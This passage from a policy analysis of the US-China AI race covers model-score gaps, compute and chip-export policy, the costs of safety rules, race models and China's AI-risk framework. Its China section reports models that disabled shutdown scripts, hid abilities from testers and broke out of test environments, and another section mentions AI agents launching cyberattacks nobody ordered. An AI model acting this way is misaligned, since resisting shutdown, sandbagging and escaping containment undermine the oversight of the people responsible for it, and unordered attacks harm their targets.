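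One of the more modest ideas in Congress has support from both parties. In November 2025 Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large companies and federal agencies report how many people they had laid off, and how many jobs they had decided not to fill, because of AI. The evidence suggests that AI is affecting employment through these unfilled jobs. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

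## How large the American lead is and whether a lead would last

The United States leads China in AI models and compute, but China has far more robots and may be ahead in using AI in industry. People who fear a decisive strategic advantage think a lead in models could soon decide everything else. Others expect the balance of power to depend on how widely countries use AI over decades, which would make a lead of a few months in models matter much less.

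### The gap between the best models

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) points out in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that the top ten no longer included any Chinese models. Two months earlier, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, had reported a gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. In April, Stanford University's AI Index had called the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead, according to Business Today (2026).

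Much of the change came from a harder version of the Artificial Analysis index, introduced on 27 October, which bases 60% of the score on tests whose questions or answers are private (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the old version, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. On the new one, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind. The gap then grew to 18 points, mostly because Anthropic released a better model.

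Private tests are harder to game, since developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* puts open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found that developers' own figures were about five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between Chinese and American developers, so the wider gap on private tests doesn't mean that Chinese developers cheat more.

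The size of the gap also depends on which questions a test includes. Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of the 70 physics problems in one test because seven leading models had solved them on every attempt. On the remaining 40, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%, a gap of 27 points. If Kimi could also solve the 30 easier problems, the gap on all 70 would be only about 15 points. The larger figure is more useful to a government that wants to know whose AI can do the hardest research. But the gap varies by task, and on a test of work in a computer terminal, Kimi beat every American model that Artificial Analysis had measured.

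### Turning points into months

A gap in points is hard to interpret, so analysts often convert it into time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares an open-weight model with the first publicly available proprietary model that matched its score on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis uses to compare old and new models on a single scale. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro stood at 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind. Gaps expressed as percentages are hard to trust because they depend on the index. Kimi's score was 8% lower than the leading score of 368, held by Fable 5.2, on the Progress Index, but 28% lower than Fable 5.2's on the Intelligence Index.

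Other estimates of the American lead are longer. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, four months behind the best closed ones. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a gap of up to nine months.

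It is also possible to calculate the delay from a rate of progress. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the measure is the length of the tasks that models can complete. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and the length that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. The delay is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings in the gap:

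5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

These figures depend on when the lead is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although the model hadn't changed, because the delay grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release. The 93 days are also only the age of the American model that Kimi matched, and Moonshot could need much more or less time to match Fable 5.2.

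The scores are uncertain as well. Epoch scored Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, at 152, with a range of 148 to 159. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150, and its GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158. On those numbers alone, Kimi K2.6 might have been eight months behind or roughly level. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because some errors affect all models in the same way.

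Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold back better models longer than Chinese companies do, the real lead is larger than the public one.

Finally, the same lead in months means a larger lead in ability when AI progress is faster. If the delay stayed at 4.4 months but the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to two, American models could handle tasks 4.6 times as long as Chinese ones, instead of 1.74 times.

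### Compute, use and robots

The gap in training compute is far larger than the gap in scores, so a lead in compute doesn't guarantee a lasting lead in models. By Epoch's estimates, xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, just over 1% as many, to train Kimi K2.5, which scored about the same six months later. The figure for Grok is speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, xAI would still have used several times as much compute as Moonshot.

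American compute also depends on allies. A chapter by Miles Brundage in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) notes that American chip designers such as Nvidia rely on manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea and on Dutch chipmaking machines. The number of chips in a country also doesn't show who controls them, because companies can run data centres abroad. Brundage cites a report that Chinese AI companies had flown suitcases of hard drives to other countries to get around American chip controls.

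The United States has $285.9 billion of private AI investment, much more than China, according to the latest AI Index as reported by Caixin Global (2026). That comparison leaves out state funding, which matters more in China.

Nobody has a comparably good measure of use across the economy. A survey may count a company as an AI user whether it uses AI to draft emails or to run its warehouse. Klaassen and McDonald's best evidence that China is ahead comes from ports and factories, but many uses of AI are in offices.

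China has a clearer lead in robotics. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, 54% of the world total, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. Many of these robots use little AI. But if AI becomes good at controlling machines, a country with millions of robots and the factories to build more will be able to use it sooner.

Some of these leads would last much longer than others. A rival can erase a lead in models with one good release, but a country without chip plants or robot makers needs years to build them.

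### How a follower catches up

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, saves a developer money because those answers can include working code or every step of a long task, which would cost far more to create from scratch. But a developer can only distil a model it can access, so distillation alone would always leave it behind the stronger model's developer.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters (*China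 taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

The main dispute is over how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. 祁 gives much of the credit to better algorithms and more efficient training.

The "several factors" view seems more likely. Kimi K3.1 Pro could hardly have beaten every American model on a test just by imitating them. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind the frontier in December, twice as far behind as Kimi, so Moonshot must be doing something well. But distillation may still have saved Chinese developers many months.

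The present gap matters less to Amodei's plan to slow down than how the gap would change during a slowdown. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the abilities that Chinese developers produce with their own compute, staff and data from those they get from the United States. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies stopped 12 points ahead while Chinese models were gaining two points a month. China would catch up in six months if all of that progress were homegrown, but would need a year if half of it came from American models and ended when those models stopped improving.

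Tilmanr and Schaeffer list other ways besides distillation that China can draw on the United States: smuggled chips, espionage, training environments that Chinese companies buy, and researchers who return home. Spies who stole a model's weights could remove the lead in that model immediately, though China would still need enough chips to run it widely. Published research spares followers from repeating failed experiments, but it helps Americans too, since China accounts for 41% of the top AI papers in Caixin's summary.

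Reaching a given level of capability also takes less compute over time. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, scored 19 points higher on Epoch's index than the original GPT-4 while using about a fifth as much training compute. These efficiency gains help followers match older models more than they help them catch the leader, which can use the same gains and has more chips.

### If AI does the research

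The argument for a decisive strategic advantage depends on AI speeding up its own development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* applies this feedback to the quality and production of chips as well as to research on algorithms. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

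Feedback in AI development turns a small lead into a huge one only if each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. If capability doubles every six months in both countries, a country that is three months ahead stays about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes six months, the second three, the third a month and a half, and so on. After eleven and a quarter months, the leader has doubled its capability four times, while a follower three months behind has doubled its own once and is partway through its second doubling. The leader is then nearly five times as capable, and the ratio keeps growing.

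Something would eventually stop this, such as a shortage of chips, electricity or time to run experiments. The argument holds only if the leader gains an overwhelming advantage before then and the follower can't steal or copy the improvements along the way.

The leader would then have to turn better AI into power, either through a "wonder weapon" or through much faster economic growth, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. The economic route takes longer, because even brilliant designs need factories and suppliers.

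### Whether AI would cancel nuclear deterrence

China could respond to an American ultimatum by threatening to destroy American cities. James Fearon, in his chapter for Perry World House, doubts that AI would take this option away. He argues that the leading country could do that only by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or building an almost perfect defence against them.

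A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full. If there were 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, the chance of all of them working would be only 37%. These numbers are invented, and a good plan would have backups, but Fearon argues that nobody could know the real chance. The defender could also make the attack harder with decoys.

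A perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough either, because a country could still smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A cyberattack might disable a country's command system, but probably only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

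Fearon uses North Korea to show how little a larger economy helps against a nuclear power. The United States is far richer and has thousands more warheads, yet it can't safely invade North Korea or make it give up its weapons. Even enormous economic growth from AI wouldn't let the United States take territory from China.

Aschenbrenner disagrees. He expects superintelligent AI to find nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. The legal researchers at LawAI think he could be right but are unsure. Others object that people can't predict what superintelligence could do, just as gorillas can't predict what people could do to them. Fearon replies that if AI can do anything physics allows, governments can't plan for it, and racing to build it wouldn't make sense either, because nobody could safely trust their own leaders with such power.

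His argument is convincing about AI that improves known ways of finding and destroying weapons. It is less convincing about abilities nobody has thought of yet, and he admits that he has no answer if AI could brainwash a country's leaders. It also doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons. A state with a large AI lead might dominate most of the world while leaving the other nuclear powers alone. That would fall short of a decisive strategic advantage, but it would still matter a great deal to countries such as Taiwan.

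### Power through wide use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding expects AI to affect the balance of power more slowly. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a technology with uses throughout the economy makes a country stronger when many industries adopt it. The country that invents it, or sells the most of it at first, may not benefit most.

Electricity shows why this takes time. When factory owners first switched from steam, many installed one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and engineers could rearrange the factory around the work. In the United States this happened mainly in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened.

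Ding finds a similar pattern in three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in advanced chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries. In the 1980s Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips but didn't overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely. According to Ding, a large supply of ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to local needs mattered more in each case than a few brilliant inventors.

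If this is right, Washington should worry less about a three-month gap between models and more about whether hospitals, builders and small manufacturers can use AI. It is unclear which country that favours. In 2023 Ding argued that China was worse at spreading technology through its economy than at inventing it, while Klaassen and McDonald believe the opposite about AI.

AI could spread faster than electricity did. A company doesn't need new wiring to use a better model, and the share of Danish firms using AI almost tripled in two years. More importantly, a capable AI system might help redesign a business around its own abilities. Motors couldn't redesign factories, which is why the engineers Ding describes were essential. His three historical cases can't show what happens when the technology can do some of that work itself.

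Ding's account also barely covers sudden military advantages. The United States gained the atomic bomb in 1945 without spreading nuclear technology through its economy. But its four-year monopoly didn't allow it to dominate the Soviet Union, so even a remarkable weapon may not be decisive.

### Evidence that would tell the two apart

If AI is accelerating AI research, equally large improvements should take less and less time. Epoch's index shows no sign of this through April 2026. The frontier rose 20 points in under 14 months between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, or about 1.5 points a month. It then rose about nine points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, or 1.1 points a month. However, Amodei says progress sped up around the summer, after those models came out.

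祁 suspects that AI-driven research may be helping American companies pull ahead of China again. A widening gap would be evidence of this, but only if other causes could be ruled out, such as harder tests, tighter chip controls or less distillation.

Comparing the leading American companies with each other is a better test, since they have similar access to chips and talent. So far the leader isn't pulling away. Google's best model was eight points behind the leader on the new index in late October and only three points behind by early December. The narrowing gap is weak evidence if all the leading companies are automating research at about the same speed, but runaway progress should eventually separate them.

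The most useful evidence for testing Ding's view would be productivity in industries that use AI but don't build it. He will look right if those industries take decades to change and the countries that use AI most widely grow fastest, regardless of which country has the best model. If companies instead reorganise within months of each new release, the comparison with electricity will look poor.

Economists might need ten years of productivity figures to confirm Ding's account, while a runaway could happen in less than a year. A government that waited for both kinds of evidence could learn that it had been wrong about the runaway too late to respond, so it has reason to measure now how much AI is speeding up research inside the leading companies.

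## What safety rules cost the lead

The American lead in AI models is three to nine months by most estimates, so a safety rule that used up a few days of it would matter little, while one that used up half a year could erase most or all of it. In November 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate the effect of safety rules on the lead in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He concluded that the rules then under discussion would barely reduce it, and that selling advanced chips to China would do far more damage.

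### From $25 million to 2%

Alexander looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. They mainly require the largest developers to publish their safety policies and the rules their models are supposed to follow, and to protect whistleblowers. Developers would also have to test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build a biological weapon, and tell the government about any that could.

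He based his estimate of what the tests would cost on two non-profits that do similar work, METR and Apollo Research. He guessed that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and rounded the total up to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% of training costs. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he thought campaigners would ask for next.

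He put America's advantage in compute at tenfold. If safety rules make training 2% more expensive, American developers can still train a model this many times as large as China's best:

10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8

Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, 2% more compute adds three to six days.

The training cost is the least certain of these inputs. The usual figure for building a leading model is hundreds of millions of dollars, not tens of billions. For a $500 million model, $25 million of tests would add 5%, before hidden costs. But a single training run may be the wrong comparison, because companies use so much compute for other things. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research. Alexander concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, but that would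 only reduce the tenfold advantage to about ninefold.

The size of the compute advantage hardly matters to his argument. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States had five times China's AI supercomputing capacity. A 2% reduction would bring that to 4.9 times.

A bigger problem is that Alexander treats delay as if it were a monetary cost. A developer with ten times its rival's compute can easily absorb another 2% in costs, but extra chips won't shorten a waiting period. A law that kept companies from using a new model for three months while inspectors tested it could take up most of a four-month lead. Alexander's estimate is convincing for rules like SB 53 because they mostly require companies to write things down and run tests alongside their other work, but it is little help in judging rules that make them wait.

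### Rules that cost time

Several proposals now under debate would delay AI developers or limit how much research they can do. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the *AI 2027* scenario, has estimated the effects.

The smallest estimate is for Anthropic's decision to start training its next model at least six weeks late. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying one training run and continuing the rest of its research.

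At the other extreme, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of compute that a company may spend on making AI more capable. Its illustrative company spends 64% of its compute this way, and the cap would cut that to 15%.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one training run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
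| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Capping capabilities research at 15% of compute | Runaway self-improvement | About a year |

The waiting periods are part of Amodei's plan for pacing. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the same 60-day wait in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that superintelligence would arrive about four months later. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Because the result comes from the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, it doesn't independently support that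 model. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, so low estimates of the delay from his measures help its argument.

Safety rules that delay more capable AI reduce the American lead only if China continues at full speed. In that case, a 90-day wait could use up most of the lead, and a year-long delay would put China ahead. The lead would shrink less if Chinese developers had less American work to copy.

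Anthropic's six weeks barely reduce the United States' lead and give society almost no extra time. They may still be worthwhile, because a better-guarded model is safer even if it arrives on the same day.

### What chip sales would do

The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) compares the chips each country would gain in 2026 under nine sets of assumptions, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's flagship B300. American firms would produce 6.89 million B300 equivalents, and buyers in the United States would get three-quarters of them, or about 5.17 million. China would produce 167,000. If China could neither buy nor smuggle American chips, the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China.

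Smuggling at the 2024 rate would give China another 276,000 and reduce the American advantage to about 12-fold. Sales of the B30A, a version of the flagship with half the performance at roughly half the price, would reduce it much further if Washington allowed them. In the report's middle case, China buys 45% of what Nvidia had planned to make, close to two million flagship equivalents. The American advantage then falls to 2.4-fold, or to 1.7-fold if Nvidia can't expand production and has to take those chips from other customers. In the most extreme case, China ends up slightly ahead.

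Safety rules would have to make training in America about five times as expensive to cut the advantage from 12-fold to 2.4-fold. Nobody is proposing a testing rule that would raise costs nearly that much.

But the twofold figure is for a sale that Trump turned down. He refused to let China have Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B30A, and in December 2025 allowed sales of the older H200 instead. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* describes this as a compromise between strengthening Nvidia's position in world markets and protecting the American advantage in AI. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) calculated that unlimited H200 sales would leave the United States with 1.2 to 6.7 times as much new compute as China. The range is wide because it depends on how many chips China wants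 and on whether American companies can use a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic that the H200 doesn't support.

### Current policy

Sales have been limited. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department reviews H200 applications case by case instead of presuming denial. China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers have received, and sellers must certify that American buyers won't face shortages.

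By 11 May the department had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips requested for companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. The approved chips may not all have been delivered, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

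At the Institute for Progress's conversion rates, 880,000 H200s are equivalent to about 230,000 flagship chips. If all had reached China, they would have cut a 31-fold advantage to about 13-fold. That loss is much larger than Alexander's 2%, but the advantage would have stayed well above twofold. The Carnegie Endowment likewise argues that what matters is whether China gets a few hundred thousand chips of this class or several million.

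Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres and chip exporters must now check who owns and controls their customers. Exporters also need licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia in a scandal involving an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (CBS News, 2026) links the rule's timing to fears about this kind of access.

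Bessent said four days later that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older chips needed no further restrictions. Congress disagrees and is adding three bills on chips and chipmaking machines to the annual defence bill, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). All three were in the House text by 8 December, and Congress was on track to pass them within days (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

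### The argument for selling

Supporters of selling Nvidia's chips to China argue that each one sold there takes a sale from Huawei. They say this leaves Huawei less money to develop better chips, keeps Chinese programmers writing software for American hardware, and gives Nvidia more to spend on research. The Cairo Review estimates that export controls cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and expects the damage to their research budgets to last a decade. It adds that China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals.

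The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to satisfy Chinese demand. It put Huawei's 2026 output at 1% to 2% of American production, so imports would add to China's compute instead of replacing Chinese chips. Beijing can also guarantee customers for Huawei by keeping American chips out of important industries.

This reply is strong for the next few years but weaker for the 2030s, when Chinese factories may be able to supply the whole market and lost sales would hurt Huawei more. Beijing's behaviour also gives the sellers some support. Chinese regulators have banned purchases of weaker Nvidia chips, and in early 2026 Nvidia halted H200 production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. If American chips did nothing to hold back Chinese chipmakers, Beijing would have less reason to keep them out, although it may have been bargaining for better chips.

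Selling chips to China could also leave fewer for Americans. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) found little public evidence of this for H200s already in Nvidia's warehouses, which few American customers were buying new. Making more H200s could reduce American supply, because the memory, factory time and packaging could go into better chips. The paper estimated that producing 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 Blackwell chips, so that Americans would lose 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained.

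### Is it inconsistent to oppose safety rules and support sales?

Alexander argues that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules don't take the race with China seriously. He says they oppose rules that might set the US back by 1% or 2%, on the grounds that China could catch up, yet support chip sales that could erase most of the US compute advantage. His main example is David Sacks, who fought AI safety regulation as a White House adviser and questioned whether selling chips abroad was bad for the country.

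Sacks can respond that he measures success by market share. But he also expected AI to run the armies of the future, which is hard to reconcile with being relaxed about how much compute China has. The criticism applies to anyone who opposes safety rules because they fear Chinese military power or better Chinese models.

Alexander finds a similar inconsistency in two other arguments for selling chips to China. Some say that scarcity forces Chinese engineers to become more efficient. If so, strict safety rules should also make American engineers more efficient by making compute scarcer for them, but the same people never say that. Others want to keep the American lead modest so that China doesn't panic and put everything into making its own chips, so they have little ground to object that safety rules might shrink the lead.

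The inconsistency is evidence about these people's priorities, but it doesn't show that safety rules are harmless. Someone who opposed both chip sales and safety rules on the same grounds would be consistent, so their argument would need a different answer.

### Costs that don't appear in a training budget

Alexander concedes that some AI laws could do real damage. Colorado's 2024 act, which the state has since replaced, would have covered schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI to make important decisions. They would have had to assess every year whether their systems discriminated, tell people when AI was involved and let them appeal. OpenAI can afford lawyers to handle such requirements. A small employer might decide that a tool for sorting job applications isn't worth the trouble, and a start-up selling such tools might never find enough customers.

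China is probably strongest in putting AI to use, so rules on AI users could hurt the United States where its advantage is smallest. Nobody has a good measure of the damage, because compliance budgets don't include companies that decide against buying an AI system over legal concerns. But Danish firms have taken up AI quickly despite the EU's strict data protection law, so heavy regulation doesn't have to prevent adoption.

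Safety rules also become more demanding over time, and Alexander's forecast of how much already looks too low. He expected the next demands after SB 53 to cost about as much again. Thirteen months later, California senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would cap the share of compute that the biggest developers spend on frontier research and make them wait before using new models for that research. The bill leaves the cap and the length of the wait blank. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) hope, "quite optimistically", that it might provide an extra year. They have advised one of the bill's sponsors, and they warn that companies could avoid both limits by doing their research with smaller models.

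SB 27 is only a bill, but a company that fought SB 53 because it expected something like SB 27 to follow would have had a reasonable concern. SB 53 may not have made the new bill more likely, though. Legislators might have wanted stronger rules anyway after AI became much more capable and AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had ordered.

Early rules could prevent harsher ones by making an AI disaster less likely. Alexander compares the panic that might follow such a disaster to what happened to aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If modest rules halved the chance of a disaster, he thinks they would be worth 1% of training costs. He adds that some safety measures help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 requires developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. He may therefore be right that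 nobody yet knows whether modest safety rules shrink or extend the lead.

### How racing changes the choice of safety

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, a simple mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.

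A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Winning that way is worth nearly *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Cutting safety to win pays whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the most caution the leader can afford is

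*s* = Δ/*e*

or complete safety, if Δ is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Believing that a rival's victory would be the worst possible outcome therefore makes the race more dangerous, even if the lead stays the same.

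In the model, a safety rule can also backfire if it binds only the leader. Suppose enmity is 1, the lead is 0.3 and a law makes the leader choose a safety level of at least 0.5. The follower can then win with a safety level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 70% to about 80%. If the rule binds both teams, the leader still wins and the chance falls to 50%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase when there are more teams or when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

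The model leaves out that real races have more than one prize and that countries can change their minds along the way. Its most important simplification is that it measures the lead, Δ, as a fraction of what complete safety would require. If complete safety required 2% of compute, the United States could easily spare it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, in which case a lead of a few months would cover only a small part of the delay. People who disagree about whether the United States can be cautious and keep its lead may really be disagreeing about how hard alignment is.

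Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which investment in safety can raise the total risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an immature system has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and a mature one 5%, and that a government will accept up to 25% in order to be first. It waits for the mature system and runs a 5% risk. If safety research then halves both risks, the immature system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the government deploys it at once and runs four times its earlier risk. A rule against deploying any system with a risk above 5% would prevent this. The government would wait for the mature system, whose risk the research has cut to 2.5%.

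## How China ranks the risks and whether both governments can accept limits

A safety rule can bind both the United States and China only if China's government wants one or accepts one under pressure. Many Americans assume it never will. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a common argument that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Thompson has often heard people in the AI industry justify American strategy by what China will do, just after admitting they aren't China experts.

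### Development first, under Party control

China's main national AI strategy is the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council launched in 2025. Its best-known targets are for adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded. Transformer reports that the strategy never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with China's demographic problems.

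The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions general AI only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so it may suggest a widely useful tool more than a machine that outthinks people. China's top economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which is close to Jeffrey Ding's view of how technology makes countries powerful.

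The government's fullest statement on safety is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026 by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The committee gives development and safety equal weight in one clause and calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" in the next. But it also takes loss of control seriously, warning that AI has begun to improve itself and that its progress might outrun human foresight and control. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of test environments into real computer systems.

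The same list of risks includes American policy. Under supply-chain security, the committee says that certain countries are using technological monopolies and export controls to cut others off from chips, software and services. Chinese officials can present this as a safety problem, though an American official would probably call it a trade dispute. The framework isn't binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can use it to judge companies.

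Lee argues that Americans mainly weigh safety against speed, while Chinese officials weigh control against speed. Her best evidence is an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which also came out in September. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security. He worried that hostile forces would use fake audio, video and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more home-grown technology, but he didn't propose slowing down.

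China also has researchers who worry about catastrophe. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has set "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, and Zhipu signed the safety commitments that leading AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. Lee thinks these researchers have far less power than the security and industrial ministries. A Chinese developer has more immediate reason to fear trouble over politically sensitive content than over a dangerous capability it might reach in two years.

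Some people in Beijing also have more confidence that the state could stop a rogue AI. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes them imagining a response of shutting the system down, imposing an internet blackout and rounding up those responsible. China's government could probably do this faster than most. But these measures would be much more disruptive if China had met its 90% target, and they wouldn't stop a system running on computers abroad.

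China's proposals for global AI governance deal more with who should make the rules than with limits on the most capable models. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point action plan that covers safety, infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The plan treats the UN as the "main channel" for global rules. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, expects Beijing to use the new organisation to gather support before it takes positions to the UN, and thinks Beijing's larger aim is to make state control of AI the international norm. Developing countries have joined China's seminars but haven't explicitly endorsed its programme. The 2026 safety framework goes a little further than the action plan's general language by calling for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks.

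### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

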